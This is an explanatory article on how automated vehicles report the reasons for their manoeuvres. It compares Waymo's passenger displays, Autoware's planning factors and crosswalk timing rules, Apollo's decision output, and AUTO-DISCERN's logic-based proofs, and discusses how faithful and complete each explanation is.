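# How automated vehicles explain their manoeuvres from the conditions that triggered them

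## What it means for a car to explain a manoeuvre

An automated vehicle uses software to do some or all of the driving. The software perceives the road, chooses a manoeuvre such as braking or changing lane, and controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. Engineers call the hardware and software an automated driving system if together they can perform the whole driving task. Explaining a manoeuvre means giving the reason for it, which is usually a set of conditions, such as a red light or a slow truck ahead. Researchers and manufacturers have several ways to identify those conditions. Some planning software records them as it drives, some research systems derive the manoeuvre from them as a logical proof, and other methods reconstruct them later from logs or simulations. These methods can give different explanations, and one that satisfies a passenger may have little to do with what happened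 in the software.

When a car stops before a crosswalk and the road looks empty, a passenger may wonder why. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has long had a screen that gives passengers a reason. Fortune (2017) described a minivan that stops at an intersection because a pedestrian is about to cross. Its screen shows "yielding to pedestrians" and lights up the crosswalk. Waymo (2019) presented the same message as a statement of what the car is doing and why, shown over a simplified picture of what the sensors detect. Waymo's post describes the display but not the software that picks the message, so it doesn't establish whether the message comes from the condition that stopped the car or from a separate guess.

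A car that can talk to its passengers cannot necessarily explain its manoeuvres. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduces a voice assistant, built on Google's Gemini, that can adjust the air conditioning and answer questions about the neighbourhood. It operates independently of the driving software and has no access to real-time driving data. If a passenger asks why the car has stopped, the assistant might give a sensible answer about crosswalks, but it cannot look up the reason for that stop.

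### From sensors to brakes

An automated vehicle goes from sensing the street to braking in several stages, and each produces something different to record. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), divides the driving work into perception, localisation, planning and control. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into objects, such as a pedestrian one metre from the kerb and walking towards the road. Localisation places the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose behaviour the software plans) on a map, which shows the crosswalk. Many systems also predict where each object will go next. These stages give the planner a set of statements about the scene, usually called facts even though they can be false. The planner chooses the manoeuvre and the path, and in this example it decides to stop before the crosswalk. Control turns that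 plan into brake pressure.

A log from the control stage shows when and how hard the car braked, but not why. A log of the facts lists everything perception reported, which on a city street may be dozens of objects, without marking the one pedestrian who caused the car to brake. The planner is the natural place to record the reason, because it chooses the manoeuvre. Programmers can have it publish a short code for the reason along with the stop, as planning modules in the open-source driving software Autoware do. But the planner's record depends on the facts it received. If perception mistook a mailbox for a person, the planner's log will contain a pedestrian, and only the earlier sensor data can expose the error.

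### Three facts and a rule

A toy version of the crosswalk stop has three facts:

- crosswalk_ahead(c1): the map shows crosswalk c1 across the ego vehicle's lane.
- pedestrian(p1): perception has classed object p1 as a pedestrian.
- about_to_enter(p1, c1): the prediction software expects p1 to step onto c1 within the next few seconds.

It also has one rule, which holds for any crosswalk c and any object p:

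crosswalk_ahead(c) ∧ pedestrian(p) ∧ about_to_enter(p, c) → stop_before(c)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means that the right side follows whenever everything on the left holds. Replacing c with c1 and p with p1 makes the three conditions on the left match the three facts exactly, so stop_before(c1) follows. Such a chain from facts to a conclusion is called a derivation, or proof. Real proofs are longer, as in AUTO-DISCERN, a research system that attaches a proof to its driving decisions. The conditions on the left are triggering conditions, meaning that the system chose the manoeuvre because they held.

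The passenger's "why" could now mean four things. She may want to know what the car believed, which is shorthand for the facts the planner received. People readily use this shorthand. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) collected human explanations of vehicles in short video clips, and found that people often described the vehicle as an agent with goals and beliefs. Whether people were explaining a human driver or an automated vehicle made no difference to the perceived quality of the explanations. For the stop at c1, the answer is in a log of the planner's inputs.

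A user may also want to know which rule applied. Looking at the road is a poor way to find out, because many rules can lead to the same manoeuvre. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), a research seminar report, gives the example of a user who asks "Why is the car braking?" The car may be braking because the road ahead is in poor condition, because a speed limit applies, or because it needs to move into the next exit lane, and all three conditions could be present at once. The seminar's participants concluded that the system has to analyse a model of its own behaviour to find the correct answer.

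The derivation does not show whether the belief was true. If p1 is a man waiting for a bus who never meant to cross, the third fact is wrong, even though every step from the facts to the conclusion is valid. Checking that fact requires evidence from outside the derivation, such as camera footage or a witness.

Finally, we can ask whether the car would still have stopped if the fact had been different. Without about_to_enter(p1, c1), the pedestrian rule no longer yields a stop, but another rule might. For example, traffic may have backed up just past the crosswalk, and the planner may have a second rule against entering a crosswalk the car cannot clear. Both rules then yield stop_before(c1), so the car would still stop if either the pedestrian or the queue of traffic were removed. If the software stops searching at the first rule that matches, and that is the pedestrian rule, its log will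 omit the queue. A derivation shows that its conditions were enough for the stop, given the rules, but not whether the stop depended on any one of them. That requires a counterfactual test, which changes the condition and checks whether the manoeuvre still occurs. CEMA, a method for finding causes, does something of this kind by simulating alternative versions of the scene.

### Faithful explanation and justification

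A faithful explanation states what determined the system's choice. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) describes faithfulness as accurately reflecting the model's processing. A justification states why the manoeuvre was permissible, whether or not the system chose it for that reason. The two often coincide, but they can differ. For example, an outdated map entry might make the car stop where a pedestrian happens to be standing. "Yielding to pedestrians" would then justify the stop well, but it would be unfaithful because the map entry caused the stop. In another case, "Stopped because perception classed a mailbox as a pedestrian" could be faithful but would do little to justify stopping.

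Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) made nearly the same distinction in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They called explanations based on the system's internal state introspective, and those that justify behaviour after the event rationalizations. They argued that rationalizations can help people accept the vehicle but are less useful for understanding what causes its behaviour. In the outdated map example, a passenger who has learned that the car stops for pedestrians will be puzzled the next day, when it stops at the same place with nobody near.

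Faithful reasons are hard to collect. Kim and colleagues showed annotators 6,984 dashcam clips of people driving, more than 77 hours of video, and asked them to describe, as a driving instructor might, what the driver was doing and why. The annotators had not driven the cars, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their reasons were often rationalizations and that nobody can obtain a human account of what the vehicle's controller was "thinking". Software that learns to reproduce such sentences learns what an observer would find reasonable. Kim and colleagues tried to tie the sentences to the controller by making the text generator attend to the same image regions as the controller. This generally improved the match with the human-written reasons, but those were still observers' reasons. Omeiza and colleagues are also concerned that most driving datasets have video of the outside world but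 no data on the vehicle's internal state.

According to Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, a guidance page for developers, researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the inputs and observing the behaviour, or by comparing the explanation with one known to be correct. In automated driving, they have mostly asked users instead. *When2Talk* (2026) cites evidence that explaining why a vehicle acts can improve understanding and trust compared with describing the action alone. But a well-phrased false reason could also raise trust, which would then be misplaced.

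Explanations also differ in timing. A runtime explanation is produced or recorded while the system is driving, such as a reason code that the planner publishes as it commits to a stop. A post hoc explanation is worked out after the manoeuvre. *Context-aware, Ante-hoc Explanations of Driving Behaviour* (Grundt, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses "ante-hoc" for information about a manoeuvre that is available before the vehicle carries it out, such as a message, shown before the car brakes, that it is about to stop for someone at the crosswalk. Elsewhere in AI research, the word often describes models whose workings people can read from the start.

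The timing of an explanation does not determine whether it is faithful. An engineer who replays a complete log a week later may recover exactly what determined the choice, while a message on the screen during the stop may be a stock phrase that a separate program chose because a pedestrian was in view. Ante-hoc messages can also be wrong if the system changes its plan before it acts. The method of Grundt and colleagues also relies on an explanation model, which is separate from the planner and links traffic situations to the manoeuvres people should expect in them. How faithful its explanations are depends on how well that model matches the planner.

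### Who wants the reason

How much the reason for a manoeuvre matters, and how soon it is needed, depends on whether anyone has to act on it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), by the roles of the human and the system. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on one trip. Up to Level 2, a human remains the driver and must supervise whatever the system does. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, and SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for these levels. At Level 3, a human must still be ready to resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe stop on its own if something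 fails, but it operates only in the conditions its makers designed it for, a limit that Level 5 removes.

A driver who may have to take over needs the reason for a manoeuvre within seconds, and it must be faithful because the next few seconds of driving depend on it. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) separates displays of what the system perceives from explanations of how it uses those perceptions for a manoeuvre. Highlighting a pedestrian helps the driver know what is there, while giving a reason helps them anticipate what will happen next. Safety drivers, who are trained to supervise test vehicles, have a similar need. MIT AeroAstro mentions phantom braking, where a car brakes for no evident cause, as a decision that can leave them without an explanation.

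A passenger in a driverless taxi does not have to take over the driving. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) suggests that at Level 5 transparency may no longer be critical for safety and serves trust and comfort instead. It also cites a study in which people tended to agree that near-crashes and emergencies call for an explanation, but agreed less about ordinary driving. A three-word message on a screen may be enough to explain the crosswalk stop.

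Engineers want to know the three facts with their time stamps, which rule produced the stop, and which other rules would have produced it too. Investigators also want evidence about whether the facts were true. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, posed the Molly problem, which Omeiza and colleagues retell. In it, an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. The main clues to the cause are then what the vehicle observed and the road rules and signs it acted on.

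One record can serve several of these people in different forms. Greenyer and colleagues distinguish the information in an explanation from its representation. In their example, a navigation system routes a car off the freeway because of an accident report. An engineer can understand the detour from the raw log of traffic messages, while the average driver needs the same information as a symbol on the map. Sometimes the audience needs more information as well as another format. In a case study from *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a traffic management system sends an ambulance driver a route through a junction he cannot see clearly, along with live images. With the images, he can check whether the system's information about the junction is correct, which he could not do if he were only given a reason for the route.

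### Written rules and learned planners

When programmers write the crosswalk rule by hand, obtaining the reason takes almost no extra work. The conditions already have names that people understand, the program has to evaluate them anyway, and one more line of code can record which rule fired. Programmers mainly have to decide what to keep and how to phrase it.

A learned planner, a neural network that developers train on examples or by trial and error, has no such line. In the most fully learned version, an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images into driving commands or a path. Kim and colleagues observe that such a network has no explainable states or labels inside. Its activity consists of large arrays of numbers, and there may be no single number that stands for "pedestrian about to enter the crosswalk". MIT News described the practical problem in September 2026. A car might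 brake inexplicably and block the path of an oncoming emergency vehicle, and a person on board may have to react quickly. Omeiza and Kunze write that end-to-end systems need additional explainer models to produce explanations. Someone then has to establish that those explanations match what the planner did.

The contrast is not sharp. Many planners without any learned parts add up penalties for delay, discomfort and closeness to other road users, then take the path with the lowest total. Each penalty has a readable name, but the stop may result from several of them together, so a log that names only the largest leaves out part of the cause. Hand-written rules also usually depend on learned perception. The derivation of stop_before(c1) begins with pedestrian(p1) and does not include the reason a neural network classed p1 as a pedestrian.

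## Autoware: planning modules that report why they stop

Autoware's default planner mostly follows hand-written rules. Each of its modules handles one kind of situation, such as a crosswalk, a traffic light or an obstacle in the lane. A module that stops the car can also publish a short message giving the reason. Autoware's *Planning*, the reference page for the planner's inputs and outputs, calls this message a planning factor and defines it as "why a module stops, slows down, shifts, or turns the vehicle". Shifting means moving sideways, for example around a parked car.

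Autoware uses ROS (Robot Operating System), a framework in which programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. Each planning module publishes its factors on its own topic. Another program collects the factors and converts them into a simpler form for use outside the planner: velocity factors for stopping and slowing down, and steering factors for turns, lane changes and similar manoeuvres. According to Autoware's *Planning factors*, applications can use these simpler factors to notify people around the vehicle and to show its behaviour to operators and passengers. Engineers can also record the modules' topics to a file to read later.

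### The fields of a factor

The changelog in ROS's *autoware_planning_factor_interface package from autoware_core repo* lists what a factor contains inside the planner: the module's name, the behaviour (such as a stop), an optional detail and the driving direction. A factor also contains control points and safety factors. A control point is a place where the plan changes, such as the stop position. ROS's *ControlPoint* records its position and heading on the map, a speed, a sideways shift and its distance from the car. A safety factor describes something relevant to the module's safety judgement. ROS's *SafetyFactor* records the object's identifier, its predicted path, the start and end of the time to collision, and whether the module judged the situation safe.

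Much of this goes no further than the planner. The velocity factor that Autoware passes to outside applications has a position, a distance, a status, a behaviour type and three more fields for extra information, none of them meant for safety factors. The behaviour type is the part that works as a reason code. These are some of the standard types:

- crosswalk: there are obstacles on the crosswalk.
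- traffic-signal: the car stops for a traffic signal.
- route-obstacle: there are obstacles along the route ahead.
- run-out: something is moving towards the vehicle's path.
- no-stopping-area: there is too little space beyond an area where the car must not stop.
- rear-check: there are obstacles behind the car, in what would be a human driver's blind spot.
- lane-change: the car changes lane.

Most of these name a condition, but "lane-change" names only the manoeuvre. A passenger who reads it learns that the car is changing lane, but not whether it is doing so to follow its route or for some other reason.

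### The crosswalk module, step by step

Autoware's *Crosswalk* describes a module that compares two times, whereas the toy rule for a crosswalk treated "about to enter" as a single fact.

Engineers choose which types of road user the module considers, from pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and objects that perception could not classify. The module then draws an attention area that extends beyond the crosswalk on both sides, to include people who cross near it. It considers an object of a chosen type if the object's predicted path enters this area.

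If the crosswalk has a pedestrian signal, the module checks it next and makes the car yield to pedestrians only if the signal is green or unknown.

For each remaining object, the module finds the conflict point, where the object's path and the car's path meet, and calculates two times:

- TTC (time to collision) is the time the car needs to reach the conflict point.
- TTV (time to vehicle) is the time the pedestrian or other object needs to reach it.

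Two margins then decide between three outcomes:

- If TTC + first margin < TTV, the car will be past well before the pedestrian arrives, and it does not stop.
- If TTV + second margin < TTC, the pedestrian will be past well before the car arrives, and the car does not stop.
- Otherwise there is a risk of collision, and the module inserts a stop point into the car's path.

Engineers can make each margin vary with the time it is added to. The current documentation uses constant margins to illustrate the decision: 4 seconds for the car going first and 13 seconds for the pedestrian going first. Two other settings add a little time to the margins to keep the decision from switching back and forth. Both are zero in the example below.

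Suppose the car is 40 m from the conflict point and travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). A pedestrian is 4.2 m from the same point and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s.

TTC = 40 / 10 = 4.0 s

TTV = 4.2 / 1.4 = 3.0 s

For the car to go first, 4.0 + 4 = 8.0 would have to be less than 3.0. For the pedestrian to go first without the car stopping, 3.0 + 13 = 16.0 would have to be less than 4.0. Neither is true, so the car stops. Changing the distances while keeping both speeds the same gives the other outcomes:

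| Car's distance | Pedestrian's distance | TTC | TTV | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4.2 m | 4.0 s | 3.0 s | Stop |
| 40 m | 12.6 m | 4.0 s | 9.0 s | No stop, because 4.0 + 4 < 9.0 |
| 200 m | 4.2 m | 20.0 s | 3.0 s | No stop, because 3.0 + 13 < 20.0 |
| 150 m | 4.2 m | 15.0 s | 3.0 s | Stop, because 3.0 + 13 is not less than 15.0 |

In the last row, the pedestrian reaches the conflict point 12 seconds before the car would, and the module still plans a stop. With these margins, "risk of collision" includes much more than near misses.

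The calculation also assumes that the car will keep its present speed. The crosswalk module runs before the planner has set the car's final motion, so the car's positions over the next few seconds are not yet available. The documentation lists this as a known issue that can make the decision too aggressive or too conservative. For example, a car already slowing for a queue will reach the crosswalk later than its calculated TTC.

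### Where to stop, and the resulting factor

To set the stop point, the module starts with the stop line on the map, or a set distance from the crosswalk if there is no line, and compares this with a preferred distance from the predicted collision point. If stopping there would require braking harder than a preferred limit, the module moves the stop point forward to where gentler braking is enough, but no closer to the crosswalk than a minimum distance. Engineers can also enable a final step that cancels the stop and lets the car drive on if even this would require braking beyond a second limit.

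In the worked case, suppose the line is 5 m before the conflict point and the preferred braking limit permits a stop there. The car has 35 m to stop in, which takes a steady deceleration of 10² / (2 × 35), or about 1.4 m/s². With Autoware's default conversion program, the velocity factor would look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| behavior | crosswalk |
| status | APPROACHING, then STOPPED once the car is at the stop position |
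| distance | 35.0 m, shrinking as the car approaches |
| pose | the position and heading of the stop on the map |
| sequence, detail, cooperation | not set |

The factor inside the planner would list the crosswalk module, a stop, forward driving, and a control point 35.0 m ahead with a speed of zero. It could also include a safety factor with the pedestrian's identity and a time to collision, but the format doesn't require one, and the usage example in Autoware's guide for programmers passes an empty list.

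### A red light and a pedestrian together

Autoware's tutorial *Driving through a crosswalk* shows that the display can give two reasons for a stop when two modules hold the car at once. In a driving simulation on a map of Nishishinjuku, a district of Tokyo, the user sets the traffic light to red with nobody on the crosswalk. The car stops, and the display gives traffic_light as the only reason. The user then places a dummy pedestrian on the crosswalk while the light is still red, and the display marks both the light and the crosswalk.

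After a short time, only traffic_light may remain on the display, even though the pedestrian is still there. Moving the pedestrian slightly brings both markers back, and then only traffic_light remains again. When the user switches the light to green, the car drives on normally.

Both markers appear because Autoware's traffic-light and crosswalk modules each check their own conditions and publish the result on their own topic. This is a strength of separate modules, since a search that ended at the first matching rule would miss one of the markers.

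The tutorial doesn't explain why the crosswalk marker disappears. The most likely reason is the crosswalk module's deadlock prevention, which cancels the yield if a person stands near the crosswalk without walking and the car has already waited for a set time. Moving the dummy would make it look like someone who intends to cross, which fits the marker's return. If this is right, the display is accurate when it drops the crosswalk, because by then only the light is holding the car. A passenger who sees a person in the road might still be alarmed when the marker disappears.

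Autoware clears the factors after each publication, so a message covers only the planning cycle it came from. A log therefore needs more than one message to explain a stop. An engineer who looks at a single message from late in the wait will see a stop for a red light, while the full series also shows the pedestrian.

### Apollo's decision output

Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, instead puts the planned trajectory and three annotations in a single message, according to its *Class Architecture and Overview*, which covers the planner in the early 2.0 release. The Estop command signals errors and exceptions, such as a collision or an inability to obey traffic rules. DecisionResult is mainly for display in simulation, to help developers understand the plan. The debug information contains more detailed numerical results from intermediate steps.

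Autoware's factors are meant for passengers and operators as well as engineers, while Apollo's DecisionResult mostly serves developers. Apollo puts its intermediate numbers in the same message as the trajectory, which makes it easier to match a plan with the calculations behind it. Autoware calculates such numbers too. Its crosswalk module can show TTC, TTV and its current state as text on a debugging display, and a separate tool plots the times for each pedestrian. But these are on a different channel from the factors, so someone who saves only the factors will lose them.

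### How far to trust the code

The best argument for a reason code is that the module that inserted the stop also publishes the code. The explanations that Kim and colleagues collected, by contrast, were guesses by people watching dashcam clips. If a factor from the crosswalk module reports a stop, that module did call for one, so the explanation is faithful at least down to the level of the module.

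Under the specification, applications should receive the factors nearest first, but the default program that converts them for outside use keeps a fixed order of topics. If the car is braking for a pedestrian 35 m ahead and a red light 80 m ahead also requires a stop, a screen that shows only the first factor might display the red light.

Some reasons are not reported. The default program skips factors from modules for which it has no behaviour type, as well as any velocity factor that is not marked as a stop or a slowdown. It therefore omits one of the most common reasons for losing speed, a slower vehicle ahead, because the module that keeps the distance to that vehicle marks its behaviour as unknown. Autoware has a type for this case, adaptive-cruise, which one module sent between November 2024 and January 2025, but no module in version 2.0 sends it. A sudden stop from emergency braking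 would also lack a factor from a planning module, because Autoware's *Planning component design* places emergency braking in the control component, after planning.

The codes are also coarse. "Crosswalk" officially means that there are obstacles on the crosswalk, but the module also stops for other reasons. It stops the car before a crosswalk with no pedestrians if traffic ahead leaves too little room on the far side, as in the toy example with the queue. It can also stop beside vehicles parked before the crosswalk, because they may hide someone about to cross. The default program assigns the type by module and leaves the detail field unset, so each of these stops would appear as "crosswalk".

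This also hides reasons within a module. The check for parked vehicles doesn't run if the module is already planning to stop for a pedestrian or a queue, so the module doesn't report a parked van that would have been enough to stop the car on its own. Two modules can both report their reasons, but the checks inside one module may end at the first success, and neither arrangement replaces a counterfactual test.

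Perception errors carry over into the code a module reports, as with the mailbox mistaken for a person. According to Autoware's documentation, perception sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, which can make the car stop suddenly. An option makes the module ignore stationary objects that have newly appeared near crosswalks with traffic lights. The code also doesn't mention a missing pedestrian signal, even though this can be a necessary condition of the stop. In the planning simulator, the signal is unknown by default, and the module treats an unknown signal as a reason for caution.

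### Decisions that leave no code

A module publishes a factor only when it affects the car's motion, so the crosswalk module reports nothing if it decides that no stop is needed. This spares passengers a message about every pedestrian who didn't affect the drive, but for an investigator it is the most serious omission. If the car drives over a crosswalk with a person close by and the log has no crosswalk factor, perception may have missed the person. The pedestrian signal may have been red, or the car may have had enough time to go first. The module may also have planned a stop and cancelled it because the braking would have been too hard, or it may have stopped waiting for someone who was standing still. The missing factor doesn't show which of these happened, and they would lead to very different repairs.

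Planned changes to Autoware will make rejected trajectories more important for explaining a manoeuvre. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* describes one or more generators that propose trajectories and a selector that chooses among them. According to Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface*, the selector first removes candidates that fail a safety check, such as one for traffic lights or crosswalks, and then scores the rest. The reason for a manoeuvre would then include which alternatives failed and how far the chosen trajectory outscored the others. A filter that outputs only the trajectories that pass, as Autoware's *Trajectory safety filter* does, omits which alternatives failed. Version 2.0.0 includes the selector's software but does not launch it yet.

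The same version lets users replace the rule-based modules with the Diffusion Planner, a neural network that generates the trajectory. Autoware's documentation lists this planner's outputs as trajectories, predicted objects and debugging markers, and does not include planning factors among them.

### What a log would need

The worked stop took two distances, two speeds and two margins to calculate, and the velocity factor has none of them. To recompute the real decision, an engineer would need a log with at least the following:

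- What the planner received in that cycle: the car's position, speed and acceleration, every object with its class, shape and predicted path, the state of the traffic signals, the grid that marks free, occupied and hidden space, and the exact version of the map.
- The settings: both margins and their additions, the size of the attention area, the object types that count, the braking limits, the timeouts and the list of active modules, together with the software version.
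- What the module remembered from earlier cycles, such as how long the car had been stopped, how long the pedestrian had stood still, and any object it was keeping in memory after perception had lost it.
- Any approval from a human operator, since engineers can configure a module to require one before it proceeds.

The settings are easy to forget because they rarely change during a drive, but they can reverse the car's decision. Suppose the same car is 4.0 seconds from the conflict point, and a pedestrian 8.4 m away will arrive in 6.0 seconds. With the current example margin of 4 seconds, the car stops because 4.0 + 4 is not less than 6.0. In older Autoware documentation, the example margin for the car going first rises from 0 to 1 second as TTC goes from 3 to 5 seconds. At 4.0 seconds the margin is 0.5, so the car goes because 4.0 + 0.5 is less than 6.0. An investigator with perfect data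 about this scene but the wrong settings file would therefore get the wrong answer.

Saving the results for each object would also help: the conflict point, TTC, TTV and the decision, even if the decision was not to stop. An engineer could recalculate these from the other saved data, but having the originals lets the engineer check that the replay matches what the car did. Apollo's planner already gathers the perceived obstacles, their predicted paths and the car's status into one data structure, called Frame, which would be natural to save. Autoware's debugging display shows that its crosswalk module has TTC and TTV available.

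With a complete log, the engineer can rerun the crosswalk module and change one input at a time. Moving the pedestrian from 4.2 m to 8.4 m away doesn't remove the module's stop, but moving her to 12.6 m does. If the car was also stopped for a red light, the engineer would have to rerun the traffic-light module too before concluding that the car would have driven on.

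## AUTO-DISCERN: driving decisions with a proof attached

Autoware's reason codes identify the module that stopped the car, but an engineer who wants the intermediate steps has to replay the calculation. A logic-based planner can return those steps with its decision. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) gave the fullest early account of such a planner. The paper's prototype, from the University of Texas at Dallas, chooses manoeuvres by applying rules to a list of facts and can print the proof behind each choice.

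Kothawade and colleagues based the design on their view that people recognise objects by matching patterns but choose manoeuvres by reasoning. They therefore propose leaving perception to neural networks and having a program that reasons with common sense choose the manoeuvre. They blame the lack of Level 5 cars on the use of machine learning for both tasks. Even if they are wrong about that, the design helps explain manoeuvres because every condition that can lead to one has a name before the car sets off.

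At each moment, the system takes in facts about the scene, such as the car's speed and lane, the colour of the traffic light, and the position and predicted path of each object. It also receives an intent from the navigation software, such as merging into the left lane. From these it derives an action, for example to accelerate, brake, cruise, change lane or turn.

### Rules that hold unless something prevents them

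Kothawade and colleagues wrote their rules in answer set programming, where the programmer states facts and rules and a general-purpose engine works out what follows. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), which uses the method to generate test scenarios for automated vehicles, defines an answer set as a consistent collection of statements that satisfies all the rules.

The method suits rules of thumb with exceptions, which logicians call default rules. Birds normally fly, but penguins don't. A driver behind a slow vehicle normally changes lane to go faster, unless the next lane is blocked:

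behind_slow_vehicle ∧ not next_lane_blocked → change_lane

The condition "not next_lane_blocked" holds if the engine fails to prove next_lane_blocked. Logicians call this negation as failure, or default negation. Without it, perception would have to supply an endless list of everything absent from the next lane.

Default negation also allows a new fact to remove a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary deduction. For example, change_lane no longer follows once perception detects a truck in the next lane. For the same reason, a missing fact can create a conclusion, which is dangerous if perception has overlooked the truck.

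### Searching backwards from a query

Most answer set engines first replace each variable with every value it could take, and then search for complete answer sets. AUTO-DISCERN runs on s(CASP), an engine that Arias, Carro and colleagues introduced in *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (2018). It starts from a query, such as whether the car should change to the left lane, and works backwards:

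1. It finds a rule whose conclusion matches the query.
2. It tries to prove each of that rule's conditions in the same way, until it reaches facts.
3. If a condition fails, it goes back and tries another rule.
4. To prove "not X", it shows that every rule that could establish X fails.

A successful search leaves a proof in the form of a tree of the rules and facts it used. In *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) turned such trees into English with fixed phrases. The arrow in a rule becomes "because", and "not" becomes "there is no evidence that". Programmers can replace these phrases with their own sentences.

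Arias and colleagues tested this on a program that recommends treatments for heart failure. Producing the proof made the program at most 15% slower. One query took about 0.35 seconds, while xclingo, a tool that explains complete answer sets, took nearly two minutes. xclingo had to go through 1,024 answer sets because treatments unrelated to the query could be either included or left out.

The proofs are short partly because s(CASP) normally gives one sufficient reason and leaves out the others. In another of their examples, either a lack of money or the choice of corrective lenses would be enough to rule out laser surgery for an eye patient, but the proof includes only the lack of money. Autoware's crosswalk module has the same limitation when it finds one reason to stop the vehicle and doesn't check for others. s(CASP) can list every reason, but this takes more searching.

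### From a merge to a printed proof

Kothawade and colleagues illustrate their proofs with a car that has to merge left into heavy city traffic. The car slows to a stop as it approaches the merge, and changes lane when the left lane is clear. Without their time stamps, the rules involved are:

- Reason to change lane: intent(merge_into_left_lane) → change_lane_left_conditions
- Selection: change_lane_left_conditions ∧ not neg_select_action(change_lane_left) → select_action(change_lane_left)
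- Exception: not left_lane_clear → neg_select_action(change_lane_left)
- Reason to brake: intent(merge_into_left_lane) ∧ not left_lane_clear → brake_conditions

The prefix "neg" marks a statement that something should not happen or is not true. While traffic fills the left lane, the engine cannot prove left_lane_clear, so the exception applies and blocks the lane change. The failure to prove left_lane_clear also gives the car a reason to brake. When a space opens, the engine can prove left_lane_clear, so the exception no longer applies and the selection rule succeeds.

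The printed proof for that moment contains these lines, slightly shortened here:

| Printed line | Plain English |
|---|---|
| start_drive holds (for 410, and 411) | The system has a decision for this step, probably from frame 410 to frame 411. |
| suggest_action holds (for change_lane_left) | The decision is to change to the left lane. |
| action holds (for change_lane_left) | Changing to the left lane is one of the possible actions. |
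| no evidence that neg_suggest_action holds | Nothing overrules the suggestion. |
| select_action holds (for change_lane_left) | The selection rule picks the lane change. |
| change_lane_left_conditions holds | The car has a reason to change lane. |
| intent holds (for merge_into_left_lane) | The reason is that it needs to merge left. |
| no evidence that neg_select_action holds | The exception does not apply. |
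| left_lane_clear holds | The left lane counts as clear. |
| no evidence that neg_lane_clear holds (for Lid 2, and StopDist 10) | The engine cannot prove that anything blocks lane 2 within a distance of 10, presumably metres. |
| no evidence that class holds, with Var0 not equal bicycle, bike, car, pedestrian | The engine finds no object of any class other than these four. |

Several of these lines are bookkeeping. A passenger needs to know only that the car has to merge and that the software found nothing in the way. Custom phrases like those Arias and colleagues provide could reduce the proof to roughly that.

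The last line is harder to interpret. s(CASP) can attach exclusions to a "not", so this line seems to cover every class except bicycles, bikes, cars and pedestrians. Those four would need their own branches, showing for instance that a car is present but too far away to matter. Kothawade and colleagues print only a fragment of the proof, without those branches, so their example doesn't show how the engine dealt with other cars, a merging driver's main concern.

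### Thirty-five rules on recorded streets

Kothawade and colleagues drew the prototype's 35 rules from driving manuals, existing datasets and their own knowledge of driving. One rule makes the car brake when an object in its lane is within stopping distance. Another makes it brake at a four-way intersection without signals if it did not arrive first.

The researchers first tried the rules on scenarios of their own, then timed the system on scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recordings made from a car. People had annotated these scenes by hand, so the engine's input facts did not come from perception software. The last two columns of the table below convert the times into the distance a car covers at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s).

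| Environment | Average time | Longest time | Distance in average time | Distance in longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 413 ms | 873 ms | 5.7 m | 12.1 m |
| Road | 285 ms | 635 ms | 4.0 m | 8.8 m |
| Residential | 127 ms | 657 ms | 1.8 m | 9.1 m |
| Campus | 106 ms | 469 ms | 1.5 m | 6.5 m |

These times cover only the decision. Kothawade and colleagues planned to take one snapshot of the scene per second and expected image analysis to take about half a second. Suppose a child runs into the road just after a snapshot. The car may wait almost 1 second for the next one, spend 0.5 seconds analysing it and, in the worst case measured, take another 0.873 seconds to decide. At 50 km/h, it could travel about 33 m before it starts to brake.

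The measurements come from a laptop processor, and a faster computer would shorten the times. But the time also depends on how many objects are present and how complex the action is. Three frames from a single city scene took 873, 426 and 15 ms. A system like this tends to be slowest on a crowded street, where a delay does the most harm. Tudor, Arias and Gupta (2025) had a similar problem in *VECSR*, where they used s(CASP) to control a simulated household agent. The agent's response time grew with the number of decisions available to it, and they had to optimise the program.

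There is less evidence that the decisions were good. Kothawade and colleagues report that their system decided correctly in every case they tried where a learned system had failed, but they don't give the number of cases or a score against other planners. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include Gopal Gupta from the AUTO-DISCERN team, write in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* that nobody evaluated AUTO-DISCERN in a simulator and that its evaluations were ad hoc. The 2021 results show that a small set of rules can produce decisions and readable proofs for real street scenes, but they don't show that a car could drive safely using those rules.

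### A missing car and a valid proof

In the merge proof, the engine concludes left_lane_clear because it cannot prove that the lane is blocked, not because perception has observed a clear lane. If perception reports a car 6 m away in the left lane, the engine can prove that the lane is blocked, so the exception applies and the ego vehicle brakes.

If perception misses a car in the next lane because of glare, the facts contain no obstacle. The engine fails to prove that the lane is blocked, so it treats the lane as clear and the ego vehicle merges into the car. Every step of the proof is valid, and the proof is a faithful explanation because the absence of an obstacle from the facts did determine the choice. But the proof would be identical if the lane were empty, so an investigator with only the proof could not tell the two situations apart. False facts can have similar effects, as in a 2023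 crash in San Francisco, when a robotaxi pulled over after its software misclassified a collision.

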